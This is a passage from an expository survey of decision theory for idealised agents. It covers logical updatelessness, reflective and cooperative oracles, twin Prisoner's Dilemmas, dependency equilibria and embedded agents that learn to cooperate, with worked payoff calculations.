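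Another commenter asked what a human should do against an agent like this with enough computing power to simulate the human. The human should go straight. The agent will simulate the human, prove that the human goes straight, and conclude that swerving is worth 1 and going straight is worth 0. So it swerves, even though it was meant to crash into an opponent who tried this. The first commenter agreed that the human wins and asked for a strategy that would do better.

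To retaliate, the agent would have to prove that its opponent goes straight and still not treat this as fixed when choosing what to do. This is called logical updatelessness. An ordinary updateless agent ignores the result of a coin toss when it chooses its policy, but it uses anything it can prove. A logically updateless agent goes further and chooses using the beliefs it held before doing the relevant mathematics, including beliefs about what other programs will output.

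Counterfactual mugging shows the difference if Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. Before calculating the digit, an agent might think it equally likely to be odd or even. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the digit is odd and, if it is even, rewards an agent that would have paid had it been odd. A logically updateless agent pays even after calculating that the digit is odd. It pays for the sake of a case that was never possible, whereas a coin could have landed the other way.

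Nobody knows how to build such an agent in general. Demski points out that thinking longer is a kind of updating, but an agent that has done no mathematics has very poor beliefs about what programs will do. Ideally, its early beliefs would allow for everything it might later work out, so that the best policy according to those beliefs would respond well to each result. Demski knew of no beliefs with this property. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) still listed logical updatelessness and commitment races in logical time as open problems.

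A simpler option is to be updateless about observations but update on every calculation. An agent like this never has a reason to stop thinking, but an opponent who commits early can exploit it, just as the human exploited the agent that relied on proofs. Demski is inclined to treat observations and calculations differently but isn't comfortable doing so, and suspects there is no clean division between them.

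### A few defectors among many cooperators

Updateless agents can also do worse than others without anybody making a threat. Dai imagines a population made up mostly of updateless agents, with a few that follow causal decision theory. Nobody knows which are which. The agents meet in random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. The causal agents defect. Suppose the updateless agents' choices are linked, so that they all do the same thing, and that they make up nine tenths of the population. With the usual payoffs:

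- an updateless agent that cooperates expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7
- a causal agent expects 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

The updateless agents still have a good reason to cooperate. If they all defected, everyone would get 1. If they make up a share c of the population, cooperating earns them 3c, which is more than 1 when c is more than a third. The defectors earn 1 + 4c, so they are always ahead by 1 + c.

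Whether this counts against the updateless agents depends on what they want. They get the most they can for themselves, given that their choices are linked and they can't recognise the defectors. If they cared about doing better than the causal agents, perhaps because the richer group would later take over, the payoffs would no longer describe their goals. They might then prefer to defect to deny the causal agents their advantage.

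They might also defect to discourage anyone from creating causal agents. An early version of the puzzle makes this possibility clearer. Omega has built two programs with different goals. Each cooperates if it expects to gain by doing so, given that the other reasons in the same way. Omega invites a designer to add a third program and lets the first two read its code. Two of the three then play a Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing which program they face. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

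If the designer submits a program that always defects, each of Omega's programs has an expected payoff of ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. They therefore cooperate, and the designer's program gets 6, where a cooperative program would have got 5. So even a designer who reasons exactly as Omega's programs do seems to have a reason to submit a defector.

But Omega's programs could have a policy of defecting whenever the third program is a defector. The designer's program would then get 1 instead of 6, so the designer would do better to submit a cooperator. The designer could respond by resolving to submit a defector anyway, so the outcome again depends on who commits first. And if defectors arise by chance, for instance through a random mutation, no threat will prevent them.

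### When agents can partly recognise each other

Topper tested functional decision theory (FDT) in a simulated population of agents that always cooperate, agents that always defect (as causal agents would), and agents that follow FDT. They meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. An FDT agent assumes that other FDT agents who get the same signal will make the same choice.

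At first, when the three types are equally common, FDT agents cooperate only if the signal indicates that the other agent is also an FDT agent. Their expected payoff is 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators. Topper ran the simulation with 10,000 agents. In each generation, 1% reproduced, 1% died, and another 0.1% changed to a random type. Higher earners were more likely to reproduce, and lower earners were more likely to die. FDT agents came to dominate, and they also did well in six runs with random payoffs.

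The result depends on the signal's accuracy. At 0.6 or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than the other defectors, but at about 0.65 they began to win. We can see why in a population split equally between FDT agents and defectors, after the unconditional cooperators have died out. An FDT agent that sees an FDT signal gets 4 by defecting if everyone else defects. Cooperating on that signal gets it about 3.7 at an accuracy of 0.6 and about 4.07 at 0.65.

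FDT agents also need to meet one another often enough. When defectors made up 90% of the population at the start, FDT agents took over only because mutations kept adding to their numbers. Without mutations, the ratio stayed at about 9 to 1.

Topper concludes that FDT never does worse than causal decision theory in this environment. That conclusion fails in Dai's puzzle, which has no signal. With Topper's payoffs and no signal, if FDT agents made up 90% of the population, they would cooperate and earn 6.4 each, while the defectors would earn 9.4. With Topper's signal and a population almost entirely of FDT agents, an FDT agent earns 6.7 and a defector only 4.3, because the others usually recognise the defector.

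Topper acknowledges an oddity in the model. Even when every agent follows FDT and they all know it, they still defect whenever the signal wrongly indicates that the other agent doesn't follow FDT. In a better model, agents would respond to their estimate of the probability that the other follows FDT, however they arrived at it.

Even perfect recognition doesn't always keep defectors out. Suppose agents meet in groups of three and can read each other's code. An agent that cooperates gives each of the other two 3 children, and one that defects gives itself 2. FDT-like agents that want as many children as possible cooperate whenever at least one of the others is like them. Two cooperators grouped with a defector get 3 children each, instead of the 2 they would get if both defected. But the defector gets 8, which is more than the 6 each agent gets in a group of three cooperators. The population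 settles at half cooperators and half defectors, with 3.5 children each on average. Agents that cooperated only in groups entirely of their own kind would eventually drive out both types. The FDT-like agents don't switch to this rule because each would have fewer children whenever it met one fellow cooperator and one defector.

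## Do agents that predict each other perfectly end up in Nash equilibrium?

Topper's agents can only partly recognise one another. Suppose instead that every agent can predict exactly how the others will act. It isn't obvious that this is possible.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of matching pennies to illustrate the difficulty. Carol and Dave each choose heads or tails. Carol wins a dollar if they choose the same side, and Dave wins a dollar if they choose different sides. Both are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If Carol is going to play heads, Dave predicts this and plays tails. But Carol predicts that too, so she plays tails, and Dave should have played heads. If they try to predict each other by running each other's code, Carol simulates Dave simulating Carol, and so on, so neither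 finishes.

No program can predict every program's output, because one could write another program that uses the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop, could predict ordinary programs but not programs that use the same oracle.

Game theory usually avoids the problem by allowing mixed strategies and treating players as special objects that the description of a game has to list. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted players to be ordinary parts of the world, which an agent reasons about in the same way as rocks or clouds.

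### An oracle for programs that consult it

Their solution is a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with a probability greater than p?" M can toss coins, and it can consult the same oracle. If M always stops and outputs 0 or 1, a reflective oracle must meet two conditions:

- if M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes
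- if M outputs 1 with a probability less than p, the oracle answers no.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

This freedom in the borderline case removes the contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than ½, and then does the opposite. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were more than ½, the oracle would always answer yes, so 1 − x would be 0. If 1 − x were less than ½, the oracle would always answer no, so 1 − x would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be ½, where the oracle may answer at random.

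The oracle is still informative about this program, because it answers yes if the threshold p is 0.49 and no if p is 0.51. By varying p, a program can work out another program's probabilities to any precision.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets both conditions for all such programs at once. No ordinary program can compute one, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a program that approximates one. It tries out rough answers to the first k questions and checks them by running the programs for k steps. If the answers are consistent, it refines them and adds another question. Otherwise it backtracks. The answers converge to a reflective oracle, although one can't tell at any moment how close they are.

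### Why best responses lead to a Nash equilibrium

Suppose an agent can do act 0 or act 1, and its utilities lie between 0 and 1. To choose, it writes a program E that simulates the world under each act and then outputs 1 with probability

½ · [1 + u(1) − u(0)],

where u(a) is the utility that results from act a. It asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with a probability greater than ½, and does act 1 if the answer is yes and act 0 if it is no. The answer is yes if act 1 has the higher expected utility and no if act 0 does. If they are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm.

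The simulated world can contain other agents of the same kind. When E reaches one of them, it sends that agent's question to the oracle instead of running the agent's reasoning, so the simulation always finishes.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to their questions satisfy the two conditions. Each agent does an act with positive probability only if no other act has a higher expected utility, given what the other agents' programs do, so its behaviour is a best response to theirs. Since this is true of every agent, they are in equilibrium.

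In matching pennies, let Carol play heads with probability c and Dave with probability d. Heads is worth d to Carol and tails is worth 1 − d, so her program E outputs 1 (for heads) with probability ½ · [1 + d − (1 − d)] = d. For Dave, the same calculation gives 1 − c. If d were more than ½, Carol would always play heads, so Dave would always play tails and d would be 0. If d were less than ½, Carol would always play tails, so Dave would always play heads and d would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so d = ½, and by the same reasoning c = ½. The oracle's answers in the borderline case make the players unpredictable, though neither sets out to randomise.

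Conversely, every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. In the Stag Hunt, the hunters can't choose which oracle they get. Both hunt stag under one oracle and hare under another, and under a third each hunts stag with probability 3/4.

An agent with more than two acts can compare them in pairs, keeping the better one each time, so its "acts" can be whole policies. The theorem therefore covers policy-selection games, as long as each agent consults the oracle once to choose a policy and all its instances follow that policy. The oracle's random answers are independent even when the question is the same, so if the forgetful kicker consulted it before each of her two choices, she might get different answers.

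In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Fallenstein and colleagues' agents defect. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 4q + 1. After dividing the payoffs by 5 to fit the scale, E returns "cooperate" with probability (4 − q)/10, which is never more than 0.4, so the oracle always answers no. The agents defect even against an exact copy because they follow causal decision theory. When they imagine a different act, they replace only their own output and leave the copy's as it is, so predicting the copy perfectly gives them no reason to cooperate.

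### Agents that have to learn about each other

Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who don't know each other's strategies can still learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. In their model, Bayesian players play the same game infinitely many times, and each player's prior gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies that the others actually use. This condition is hard to meet, because the best strategy against opponents who use strategies from a given set usually lies outside that set. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one set that works contains the strategies "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". The set no longer works if it also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move.

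Leike and colleagues found a much larger set that works, consisting of every strategy a program with a reflective oracle can compute. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completed the proof for Kalai and Lehrer's repeated games.

If the players don't know what game they are in, Bayesian learning can fail. In Leike and colleagues' example, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails while the other always plays heads, because each is nearly certain that doing anything else would end all future rewards. Players can avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent occasionally draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts on it for a while.

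None of this guarantees cooperation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that always defecting is also an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, although they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines a related oracle for Bayesian agents that are part of the world they predict. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) instead assumes directly that each agent's list of possible opponents includes the real ones.

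### Cooperative oracles

Agents can also use accurate predictions for something other than best responses. Suppose each prisoner asks the oracle how likely the other is to cooperate, and then cooperates with the same probability. If both cooperate with probability p, each is following its rule, whatever p is. Each expects a payoff of

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²,

which rises from 1 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1. An ordinary reflective oracle might settle on any of these values. Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, proposes an oracle that settles on p = 1.

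A response rule specifies which strategies a player is willing to use, given what everyone is doing. The set of acceptable strategies must be convex and never empty, and if a series of acceptable replies approaches a limit, the limit must be acceptable too. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one fixed point, which is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is acceptable under that player's rule. A cooperative oracle picks a Pareto optimal combination from these fixed points.

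The oracle has no other influence over the players, who still follow their code, and it must still describe their behaviour truthfully. If both prisoners play best responses, mutual defection is the only fixed point, so a cooperative oracle can't help them. It can help in the Stag Hunt, because both hunting stag is a fixed point and the other two fixed points are worse for both hunters. Demski suggested in the comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* that choosing fixed points this way would extend UDT 1.1's choice of equilibrium to agents with different utility functions. But in Chicken, none of the three equilibria is better for both drivers than another, so the oracle must pick one arbitrarily.

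A player can build its idea of fairness into its rule. The second post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players who cooperate with probabilities p and q get 2q − p and 2p − q. If each matches the other's probability, they both cooperate and get 1. Suppose instead that each thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each player then caps the other's payoff at 0.8, and lowers the cap by a tenth of any amount by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1, so that the other does best by agreeing to its terms. When two such players meet, the best outcome that both rules allow gives each of them U = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − U), or about 0.77. This is nearly a quarter less than they would get by both cooperating, but they don't end up defecting all the time.

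### Keeping spectators out

Choosing a Pareto optimal fixed point no longer rules out mutual defection if the game includes a spectator who makes no choices and whose utility is minus the sum of the prisoners' utilities. Any increase in p makes both prisoners better off and the spectator worse off, and any decrease does the reverse. Every value of p is therefore Pareto optimal, including p = 0, where both prisoners defect.

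Excluding this particular spectator wouldn't be enough. A cooperative oracle has to serve all programs, and for every program with a utility function there is another with the opposite one.

*Cooperative Oracles Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* solves this by considering who depends on whom. One player depends on another if its utility or its response rule refers to what the other does, and it also depends on everyone the other depends on. A change is a stratified Pareto improvement for a player if it meets three conditions:

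- the player is better off
- nobody the player depends on is worse off
- everyone who doesn't depend on the player acts as before.

An outcome is stratified Pareto optimal if no player has such an improvement available. The prisoners depend on each other but not on the spectator, so moving from p = ½ to p = 1 counts as an improvement for each prisoner even though the spectator loses. The spectator can't reverse the change, because he depends on the prisoners and reversing it would make them worse off. The only stratified Pareto optimal outcome is p = 1.

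With finitely many players, such an outcome always exists. We can find one by starting with a group of players who depend only on one another and picking a Pareto optimal fixed point for them. We then treat their behaviour as settled and repeat the process with the remaining players.

This method can fail with infinitely many players, because there may be no group to start with. Suppose there is a player for every integer, and each wants to output 1 as often as possible. Each player outputs 1 half as often as the player before it, or as often as it likes if the player before it never does. If player 5 is the first to ever output 1, then player 4 could always output 1 without hurting any player it depends on. Player 3 could then do the same, and so on without end, so no outcome is optimal.

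The definition therefore has a weaker version for infinitely many players, under which limits of stratified Pareto optimal outcomes also qualify. The outcome in which nobody ever outputs 1 qualifies, even though many players could do better. By the existence theorem, at least one fixed point always meets this weaker condition.

### Two technical objections

A commenter objected that this notion of dependency is "too binary". Suppose the spectator also has to choose one of the prisoners to receive an extra 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility. Everyone's utility now depends on everyone else, so the spectator's preferences count in full and any value of p is optimal again. Yet the prisoners should surely still ignore him. The post's author agreed and had no solution. Garrabrant had already called the test for dependency "clunky", since it checks whether one program queries the oracle about another, not whether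 the answer makes a real difference.

Another difficulty is that each fixed point is a combination of strategies, and there may be no oracle that makes the players use it. *Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* reports that the existence proof carries over to oracles. But the proof that every fixed point has a matching oracle requires strategies that vary continuously with the other players' behaviour, and best responses don't. In matching pennies, for example, a player's best response switches from one side of the coin to the other when the opponent's probability of playing heads passes ½.

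The post shows what can go wrong with a player who asks the oracle the same borderline question twice. The player makes move 1 if both answers are yes, move 2 if only the first is, and move 3 if the first is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the three moves have probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x:

| Behaviour | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle with x = ½ | 25% | 25% | 50% |
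| Oracle with x = 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Equal mixture of these two | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Oracle with x ≈ 0.79 | 62.5% | 16.6% | 20.9% |

Only x ≈ 0.79 gives move 1 the right probability for the mixture, but the other two moves then have the wrong probabilities. The set of behaviours that an oracle can produce is therefore not convex, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply. The cause is the same as in the penalty shoot-out, where the kicker's two separate coin tosses can't reproduce the effect of a single shared one. Agents that decide by asking a single question, like those of Fallenstein and colleagues, don't have this problem.

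### Does the oracle need a will of its own?

In the comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Demski pointed out that agents with reflective oracles play Nash equilibria simply because they maximise expected utility. Slepnev answered that a similar explanation had once made him enthusiastic about reflective oracles, but that he later realised it wasn't enough for players to do better than mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The oracle would also need a "will of its own" that pulls the players towards Pareto optimal outcomes. He came to see this as another solution imposed on the players from above.

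Slepnev's point about the Prisoner's Dilemma is a little too strong, because the players' rules can lead them to cooperate. Suppose each prisoner cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise matches the other. When two such prisoners meet, the probability p that each cooperates satisfies p = ε + (1 − ε)p. The only solution is p = 1, so they cooperate under any reflective oracle. However, a prisoner following this rule also cooperates with probability ε against someone who always defects. According to a comment on the second *Cooperative Oracles* post, the project began as a search for a rule without this weakness, or a proof that none exists.

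*Reflective oracles and superationality* extends this idea with a rule under which each player looks for small changes that would benefit both players and sometimes makes its own part of the change. The players can settle only where no such change exists, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means a Pareto optimal outcome. The simplest version cooperates even with someone who always defects, since that outcome is also Pareto optimal. A safer version defects if it would otherwise get less than it could guarantee itself. A greedier version demands a larger share, but two players who are both too greedy end up defecting.

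In the Stag Hunt, the rule can get stuck when both hunters hunt hare, because no small change helps them. Moving together towards stag starts to raise their payoffs only once each hunts stag more than three eighths of the time. A hunter could keep raising its probability of hunting stag to three quarters, hoping the other will follow. But if the other always hunts hare, the first hunter then gets ¾ on average instead of 3.

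*Distributed Cooperation* leaves the choice to the players in a different way. It divides the possible outcomes into small cells, which each player ranks by its own utility. In each round, the players adopt response rules that exclude the cells already ruled out, and a player may also exclude the cells it likes least. The post proves that this can always continue until one cell is left. A commenter found a flaw in the claim that this result is Pareto optimal. The players judge each cell by its midpoint, so a cell worth (2, 2, 3) to three players can beat one worth (100, 100, 2.9999999), even if a point near that second midpoint is worth (100, 100, 3). The author accepted this and aimed instead to show that no alternative would give every player noticeably more.

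### Which response rule should an updateless agent use?

Garrabrant thought that cooperative oracles turn the fair division of gains into an individual problem, in which each player only has to decide what is fair to itself. He called the question of how a player should decide this "wide open", and later stopped working on the series.

An updateless agent would choose its response rule from its prior, as it chooses any other policy. With a cooperative oracle, three simple rules have these payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

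| | Match the other | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Match the other** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **Always defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

This is a new game, with one pure equilibrium in which both players match and another in which both defect. If the agent's own choice gives it no evidence about the other player's rule, matching is better than defecting whenever the agent assigns more prior probability to players who match than to players who always cooperate. Matching earns 2 more than defecting against a player who matches, 2 less against a player who always cooperates, and the same against a player who always defects.

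## Can updateless agents cooperate because their choices are linked?

With a cooperative oracle, an agent that faces its own copy doesn't have to guess the copy's response rule, because both pick the same one. Even without an oracle, the copy does whatever the agent does in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and some decision theorists think this is reason enough to cooperate.

### Playing against a twin

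In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical programs play once without communicating, and each knows that the other is an exact copy. If the program is deterministic, either both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each.

A causal reasoner defects anyway, because it treats the twin's choice as fixed. Those who favour cooperating agree that neither twin affects the other. They object that an agent can never get the payoff of 5 for defecting alone if its twin always defects when it does.

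Douglas Hofstadter called this way of thinking superrationality in 1983. A superrational player assumes that others who reason as it does will reach the same conclusion, so it asks which conclusion would be best if everyone reached it. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies the idea to agents in parts of the universe too far apart to ever interact. If some of them resemble humans, a human who takes their values into account gets evidence that they are doing the same for human values.

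The twins don't have to be perfect copies. Suppose that the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability r, whichever choice that is. Then:

- cooperating is worth 3r + 0 × (1 − r) = 3r
- defecting is worth 1 × r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r.

Cooperating is better if r is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. The threshold depends on the game. In Chicken, swerving is worth 1 + 2r and going straight is worth 4 − 4r, so a driver should swerve if r is greater than ½.

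A high rate of agreement doesn't justify cooperating if it comes from the other player's habits. Someone who cooperates 90% of the time regardless of what the agent does will usually match a cooperator, but defecting against that person earns 4.6, while cooperating earns 2.7. Let p and q be the probabilities that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates and if the agent defects, respectively. Cooperating is better if 3p > 1 + 4q.

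### Linked choices and updateless choices

An agent doesn't have to be updateless to cooperate with its twin. The twins observe nothing before they choose, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act, and updating and updateless agents do the same calculation. Whether an agent cooperates depends only on whether it treats its twin's choice as fixed.

Counterfactual mugging requires both ideas. If an updateless agent treats Omega's prediction as fixed, the policy of paying costs it $50 on average and gains it nothing. An agent that recognises the link but updates on seeing tails also refuses, as evidential agents do. Only an agent that is updateless and also recognises the link will pay:

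| | Treats others' choices as fixed | Treats others' choices as linked to its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Updating agent** | Defects against its twin, refuses Omega | Cooperates with its twin, refuses Omega |
| **Updateless agent** | Defects against its twin, refuses Omega | Cooperates with its twin, pays Omega |

There are also two accounts of the link. An evidential agent treats its choice as evidence of what its twin will do. An agent that follows functional decision theory treats both choices as outputs of one computation, so its decision determines both. The accounts agree about exact copies but can differ about two people who reason differently, who might still make similar choices because they grew up together. One person's choice would then be evidence about the other's without determining it. The equilibrium concepts below only require that one agent's choice be evidence about another's.

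### Dependency equilibrium

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced dependency equilibrium in 2003, with the Prisoner's Dilemma in mind. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, develop it for games with any finite number of players. They start with a joint probability distribution p over all combinations of acts, which they prefer to interpret as the players' beliefs. If player i does act a, its conditional expected utility is

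Vᵢ(a) = Σ p(b | a) · uᵢ(a, b),

where b runs over the combinations of acts that the other players might choose. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every act that a player does with positive probability has the highest Vᵢ of all that player's acts. If the players' acts are independent, p(b | a) is the same for every a, and the condition is the same as Nash's.

The formula breaks down for acts with probability zero. If both players are certain to cooperate, p(b | defect) is zero divided by zero. Spohn's solution is to approach p through a sequence of distributions p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, each of which gives every act a positive probability, and to compare the limits of the conditional expected utilities. For mutual cooperation, we can use

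pₙ(both cooperate) = 1 − 1/n and pₙ(both defect) = 1/n.

Given either player's choice, the other is certain to make the same one, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. These values don't change for any n above 1, so they are also the limits, and mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

The definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists, and not every sequence supports mutual cooperation. If each player defects by mistake with probability 1/n, independently of the other, then a player who defects can still expect the other to cooperate. The expected payoff from defecting then approaches 5, so this sequence doesn't support mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, because it is a Nash equilibrium. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025), a study of the mathematics of dependency equilibria, mentions a slightly stricter treatment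 of zero probabilities under which some Nash equilibria no longer qualify, but it deals mostly with cases where the problem doesn't arise.

Some dependency equilibria are mixed. In one, each player cooperates half the time, and the two make the same choice with probability 5/7. That is the threshold at which cooperating and defecting have the same expected payoff, 15/7 (about 2.14).

Correlated equilibrium also allows the players' acts to depend on each other, but the only correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. If a player receives a signal to do a and considers doing a′ instead, it still uses p(b | a) to predict the others' acts, because disobeying wouldn't change their signals. A prisoner whose signal is to cooperate would therefore defect, since defecting earns more against any fixed belief about the other prisoner. In a dependency equilibrium, a player considering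 a′ uses p(b | a′) instead.

### Which outcomes can linked beliefs support?

In game theory, a "folk theorem" is a result showing that a game has a great many equilibria. Treutlein proves one for dependency equilibria by showing that any Pareto improvement over a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. This generalises an earlier result of Spohn's to games in which the players have private information.

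In a game without private information, the proof starts with a Nash equilibrium and an outcome that is at least as good for everyone. Suppose the players almost certainly produce that outcome, but with a small probability they all play the Nash equilibrium instead. A player who departs from the outcome must then conclude that the others are playing their equilibrium strategies. No act earns more than the equilibrium payoff against those strategies, so departing doesn't help. As the small probability shrinks to zero, the outcome becomes a dependency equilibrium.

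It follows that the Nash bargaining solution is a dependency equilibrium if the players would otherwise end up in a Nash equilibrium. But so are many other ways of dividing the gains.

Spohn and colleagues show that the starting point can be any dependency equilibrium, and that every player expects at least as much as it could guarantee itself. In Chicken, this rules out an equilibrium where the drivers are certain to crash, because a driver who swerves always gets at least 1. The other three outcomes are all dependency equilibria. The two where only one driver swerves are also Nash equilibria, and the one where both swerve is better for both drivers than the mixed Nash equilibrium.

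Linked beliefs can also make things worse. In the game that Alice and Bob win only by pressing the same button, each might be certain that whichever button they press, the other player will press the other one. Both players then expect to lose either way, so neither has a reason to prefer one button, and always failing to coordinate is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn and colleagues consider an extra rule that rational players should choose a Pareto optimal equilibrium. This rule would solve Alice and Bob's problem, but not the conflict in Chicken.

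A two-player game with two acts each usually has a continuous family of mixed dependency equilibria, because only three equations constrain the four unknown probabilities. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies an intermediate concept in which a graph of the players determines whose choices may depend on whose. Knowing the right graph would reduce the number of equilibria.

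Even a perfect link may not make cooperation worthwhile. In an example from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, each player has one of two types with equal probability. A cooperative act produces 2 units of utility for players of either type, including the one who acts. A selfish act produces 3 for players of the same type and nothing for the others. If there are k other players and everyone makes the same choice, then:

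- cooperating is worth 2 + 2k
- acting selfishly is worth 3 + 1.5k.

With one other player, cooperating is worth 4 and acting selfishly is worth 4.5, so even perfectly linked players don't cooperate. With ten others, cooperating is worth 22 and acting selfishly is worth 18. Cooperating is better whenever there are more than two others, because what a player gains from the others' cooperation then exceeds what it gives up by cooperating.

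### Agents whose beliefs include themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, addresses where players would get linked beliefs and whether experience would support them. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment but treats its own policy as separate from it. An embedded agent has beliefs about "universes", each of which describes the agent's own policy as well as everything around it, including the other agents.

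An embedded agent therefore learns from its own acts. Let h be what has happened so far, a the agent's act, and b the acts that the others choose at the same time. The agent predicts

ρ(b | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) · λ(b | h),

where λ runs over the possible universes and w is the weight that the agent gives each one. Within any one universe, the players choose independently once we know h. The agent's act appears only in the weights. If it cooperates, it gives more weight to universes in which its policy cooperates, and if many of those contain copies of it, it also expects more cooperation from others.

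If the agent's beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about everything else, its acts give it no evidence about the other agents, and it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent. In repeated games, such agents approach a Nash equilibrium under the conditions that Kalai and Lehrer identified.

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for embedded agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to that agent's beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

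An embedded equilibrium removes that freedom. All the agents know one another's policies and share a distribution q over possible universes. An agent uses the true probabilities to evaluate acts it sometimes takes under its policy, and q conditional on the act to evaluate acts it never takes. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, q might include only universes in which both players do the same thing. A player who considers defecting then concludes that the other would defect too, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. If q instead implied that the other would still cooperate, defecting would be better.

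Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but not vice versa. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a suitable q. If agents also receive private signals, embedded equilibria can reproduce every dependency equilibrium. The signals are necessary because a dependency equilibrium may contain correlations that agents couldn't produce by randomising separately.

### Defecting until the evidence is good enough

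Meulemans and colleagues show how two embedded agents might learn to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In their version, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent cares only about the current round, so it has no reason to cooperate for a later reward.

The agents are identical, but they don't know this. Each assigns prior probability α to the other having exactly the same policy, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same distribution as its own.

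Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting against a copy, and 1 less against an independent player, whatever that player does. The agent therefore cooperates if it thinks the other player is more likely to be a copy than not. In the first round, this requires α to be greater than ½.

If α is smaller, both agents start by defecting. Each then sees the other make the same move. A copy was certain to do that, but an independent player might not have, so the agents become more confident that they are copies. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have made the same moves so far. The agents cooperate once

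α > m / (1 + m).

For example, suppose α is 10% and each round of defection rules out half of the remaining policies by weight. The agents cooperate only once m falls below 1/9. It is 1/8 after three rounds and 1/16 after four, so they defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. By then, each thinks there is a 64% chance that the other is a copy. They keep cooperating because m can't rise again.

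Some agents never reach this point, because mutual defection is no evidence against a policy that always defects when the other player does. If such policies have 20% of the prior weight, m never falls below 0.2, and agents whose α is 1/6 or less defect forever. That outcome is also an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, so which equilibrium the agents reach depends on their prior.

Meulemans and colleagues study repeated games in which the players see every past move and know their own payoffs. They prove that embedded agents get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their priors give some weight to the actual universe and don't rule out any sequence of moves. If the agents also share a prior over sequences of moves, their behaviour gets arbitrarily close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

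The guarantee is much weaker if the agents see only part of what happens and have to learn what their acts are worth. They still approach a kind of subjective equilibrium that allows for private information. But in this general setting, any combination of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. An agent may never try an act that it wrongly believes is catastrophic, like the Bayesian players who get stuck in a bad pattern of matching pennies.

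Ordinary Bayesian agents can also learn to cooperate in this setting if they believe the environment copies their moves. Each then thinks it is causing the other to cooperate. This belief is false, but nothing the agents observe contradicts it.

### Where does the link come from?

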